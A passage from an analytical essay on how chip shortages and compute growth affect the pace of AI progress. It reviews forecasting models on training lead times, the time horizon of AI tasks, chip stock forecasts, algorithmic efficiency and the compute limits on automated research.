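Edelman and Ho concluded that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would own or rent a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, the date moves to around 2035. (They call this a trillion-dollar cluster, but the argument concerns a company's whole stock of computing, which may be spread over many sites.)

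A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases above $15 billion, but the delay in reaching it is about five years because the extra time accumulates. If a tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time, a 2.2-fold increase, which is about a third as large on a logarithmic scale, adds about four months. Each 2.2-fold increase therefore takes about four months longer than the one before. Five of them raise $15 billion to about $770 billion and take an extra 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 20 months, or five years. The result depends heavily on the assumed lead times. Edelman and Ho think it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, in which case the same calculation gives a delay of 20 months and a date of about 2032.

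Paying for one enormous expansion would avoid most of these repeated waits, but Edelman and Ho think investors won't do it because the returns are too uncertain. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a system a thousand times larger would cost around $10 trillion. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see how much the products earn, and then decide whether to continue. If construction takes longer, investors get that evidence later, which delays the next investment.

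They make an exception for a developer that moves existing accelerators from other work into training. Its largest runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if its total computing grows more slowly. If the total grows threefold a year and training fivefold, training's share rises by two thirds each year. Starting from 20%, it would reach 33%, 56% and then 93% after three years, leaving almost nothing for experiments or customers.

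Later evidence weakens the claim about investors. In November 2025 Anthropic had annualized revenue of less than $9 billion and announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the plan, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Google TPU systems and $15.2 billion for five data centres, without waiting to see how much revenue the finished systems would bring in. Suppliers took on part of the risk, with Broadcom agreeing to cover losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt, up to a limit, and Google partly guaranteeing the data centres' rent. But lenders provided the other $4.5 billion of TPU debt without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on the guaranteed debt.

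The partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, the computing systems would cost up to about $700 billion, and it is unclear whether suppliers could guarantee debts that large. Even if they could, builders would need time to finish the data centres and factories.

### A model linking computing to the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing would slow AI progress. It measures AI ability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

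Their model has two equations:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If A doubles, a training run achieves what previously took twice as much compute. λ determines how much an increase in experiments speeds up research, and β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find.

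Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. More experiments raise this rate, but each improvement raises A and so lowers it. The two effects balance when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at:

**growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g**

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite 0.95 for λ/β, so the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. If compute grows twofold a year, the horizon doubles about every 14 months.

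For this to hold, ε has to stay constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single value of ε explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training data. The gains levelled off a little for the largest models.

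The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press. In it, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Predicted delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, completed half the time | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, completed half the time | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, completed 80% of the time | 7 years |

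Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would happen during the slow period. If ε declines as models grow, as the levelling off may indicate, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

The past trend gives the model only limited support, because computing, spending and the number of researchers all grew steadily during those years, and the trend can't show which of them made the time horizon grow. Adding human researchers to the equations changes the result little. If their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

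The assumption that algorithmic progress comes only from experiments has a much larger effect. Under this assumption, a million automated researchers would add nothing without more computing for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out rapid self-improvement through software. Their predicted delays are therefore for a world in which AI doesn't greatly speed up its own development.

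### How the AI 2027 forecast has held up

Dean forecast in April 2025 that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. He expected chip production, measured by area, to grow 1.65-fold a year and computing power per unit of area to grow 1.35-fold.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The last two figures in the table extend that trend to later sales.

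| End of year | Dean | Based on Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | about 137 million |

The forecast was therefore close for 2025 and will probably prove too low for 2026. The figure for 2027 is much less certain, because Epoch AI sees some signs, not statistically significant, that growth is slowing further. Sales figures also overstate how much compute developers can use. If installation takes one or two quarters, only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025.

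Dean correctly expected packaging and memory to limit production. He thought a logic wafer shortage was very unlikely before 2028, but TSMC's 3 nm lines were almost full by the end of 2025.

His forecast for the leading developer was also slightly too low. He expected its computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Yet the largest training runs appear to have fallen behind his forecast. He projected a run of 4×10^27 FLOP by February 2026, eight times the size of the largest on record, Grok 4's. Under the earlier estimate, GPT-6 Astra's run reached that size only if it lasted nine months and used 8-bit arithmetic, and Astra came out in September. Developers seem to have used much of their extra computing power for other work.

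The accuracy of the chip forecast is weak evidence about the rest of AI 2027. In the scenario, AI makes research 4 times as fast in early 2027 and 2,000 times as fast by the end of that year. Dean says the parts of his supplement on AI research depend far more on the scenario than the chip forecast does.

### Whether better algorithms make up for scarce chips

A developer short of chips can still make progress by finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text. That time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

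If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, they would make up for part of a delay in the example run. Suppose late chips postpone the run by 60 days. If the developer can use the improvements found in the meantime, an equally good model needs about 19% less compute, and training takes 72 days instead of 88. The model is then finished 44 days late instead of 60.

Recent benchmark scores also support the case for algorithms, because a better training method coincided with faster progress even though growth in new computing capacity had slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points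 a year. Meanwhile, growth in the computing power of newly sold chips had slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold.

However, growth in the leading developers' own computing did not slow in the same way, as OpenAI's fourfold increase shows. Reasoning models also need a lot of reinforcement learning, which uses accelerators. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing. If developers find better algorithms by running experiments, a chip shortage slows both training and the search for ways to train with less computing. In the time-horizon model, algorithms account for nearly half of progress, and that half slows in proportion to the rest. Algorithms can therefore compensate for a late delivery much better than for years of slow growth in computing.

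### Automated research and computing for experiments

AI could change this if it did the research itself. OpenAI's researchers already use coding agents heavily. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that this use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month. A shortage of chips would soon limit growth at this rate. If the agents used a thousandth of OpenAI's current computing power, they would need all of it after ten months of doubling.

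Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether a shortage of computing power would still limit research if AI could do all the thinking. Some people argue that it would not, because more and better thinking can reduce the need for experiments. Researchers with more time can choose more promising ideas, design each test more carefully and learn from small models before training large ones. Others argue that researchers eventually have to test an idea at nearly full size, however much they think about it first. Each such test takes more computing power as the best models grow.

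Economists describe this disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, thinking can largely replace computing, but if it is below 1, research needs both, and the scarcer one limits the result. The table is based on the assumptions that both inputs have equal weight and that AI multiplies the amount of thinking while computing stays the same.

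| σ | Useful research effort with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 2.5 with ten times the thinking, and by a factor of 165 with a thousand times. Modest gains from today's coding agents are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI replaced researchers entirely.

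Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far each company shifted from staff to computing as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The estimate was 2.58, which would mean that computing and thinking can easily replace each other. When they instead measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

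The estimates differ because computing became much cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. A fixed budget bought far more computation in 2024 than in 2014, but the computation needed to train the largest models grew even faster.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had to guess some wages and assumed that research always used a third as much computing as training. One version of the time-horizon model, published three months later, assumes that training uses a tenth of all research and development computing, so experiments use nine times as much as training. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's results if the real ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their data also end before AI did much research.

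How far compute delays slow AI progress depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. If that advantage stays fixed, it doesn't change whether progress eventually stalls. But if AI kept getting better at learning from small tests, the same accelerators would support a growing number of useful experiments, and the shortage would matter less each year. Developers could investigate this by recording how often ideas that succeed in small tests also succeed at full size, and whether AI predicts this better than people do.

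Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing. In their basic model, it does if:

**effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on new discoveries) > 1**

Each effect is the percentage change caused by a 1% increase. The first is usually below 1, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Suppose it is 0.4 and the other two are 0.8 and 0.9. The total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.12, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of experiments halves the last effect to 0.45, the total falls to 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.45) = 0.76, and growth gradually slows.

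Using the available data, they calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents launched, and that it has been rising recently. This is a rough estimate based on how much faster engineers report working. To improve it, they ask companies to publish their spending on experiments, staff and running AI for research.

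Other models assume an answer to the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI can replace human thinking in research, but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. The time-horizon model includes compute shortages but leaves out the thinking that research requires.

Even AI 2027 includes a shortage of experiments. Dean expects the leading developer to raise the share of its computing used for experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% by late 2027. It would then use only 6% to run AI researchers, because additional ones would have too few experiments to work with. The scenario's extreme speed-up therefore requires AI to learn far more from each experiment than people do.

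### Scarce chips and steady progress in 2025 and 2026

The capabilities index kept rising at the same rate over the past two years, even though chips were scarce and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026. The highest score rose from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 15 points a year. It then rose to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, again about 15 points a year. At first sight, this seems to support the view that shortages matter little.

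The index is too imprecise to show the effect of the pauses. At a rate of 14 points a year, a two-week stop by every developer would lower the score by about half a point, and a six-week stop by 1.6 points. The 90% interval for the score of Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June, is more than six points wide. Competition also makes delays harder to detect. If OpenAI had held back Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 would have held the record in September with 164 points, and the record would have been only about seven weeks behind.

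The leading developers have not had a prolonged slowdown in computing, the effects of which would be easier to see. Chips were scarce because demand grew faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from. Leading developers can also take over computing capacity from others. Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. When prices rise, smaller customers may have to give up capacity while the best models continue to improve.

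The chips used to train the latest models also predate the worst of the shortage. In the example, 202 to 354 days pass between the accelerators' arrival at a finished site and the model's release. On that timetable, a model released in early September 2026 used chips delivered between September 2025 and February 2026. Manufacturing takes seven months before delivery, so the developer or its supplier had to order them by July 2025, and probably much earlier. Chip production became the tightest limit only in 2026, so most of its effect on new models should appear from 2027. Edelman and Ho's exception, in which developers move existing computing into training, also applies to this period.

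Leading developers cannot increase their computing faster than the rest of the industry indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold, they will use about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 80% in about three years, near the end of 2028. After that, their computing can hardly grow faster than world production. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

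Progress would continue after that point. If manufacturers sold the same amount of computing power every year, the world's stock would still grow. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, so the latest year's sales make up two thirds of it. It would then grow by 67% in the next year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. If the leading developers' computing power grew at the same rate, progress under the time-horizon model would run at 46%, 31% and then 23% of its rate when computing power tripled. Those who expect algorithms or automated research to compensate would predict a much smaller decline.

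Evidence to decide between these predictions could come in the next few years. If the leading developers' computing grew half as fast and the index slowed in proportion, the highest score would rise by about 7 points a year instead of 14. The 7-point shortfall after one year might be hard to distinguish from measurement error, but it would grow to 14 points after two. The comparison would require recalculated scores for the older models, because Epoch AI changed how it computes the index in November 2026. It would also require checking whether the models do better at real work. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on its own staff's tasks that same month, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.
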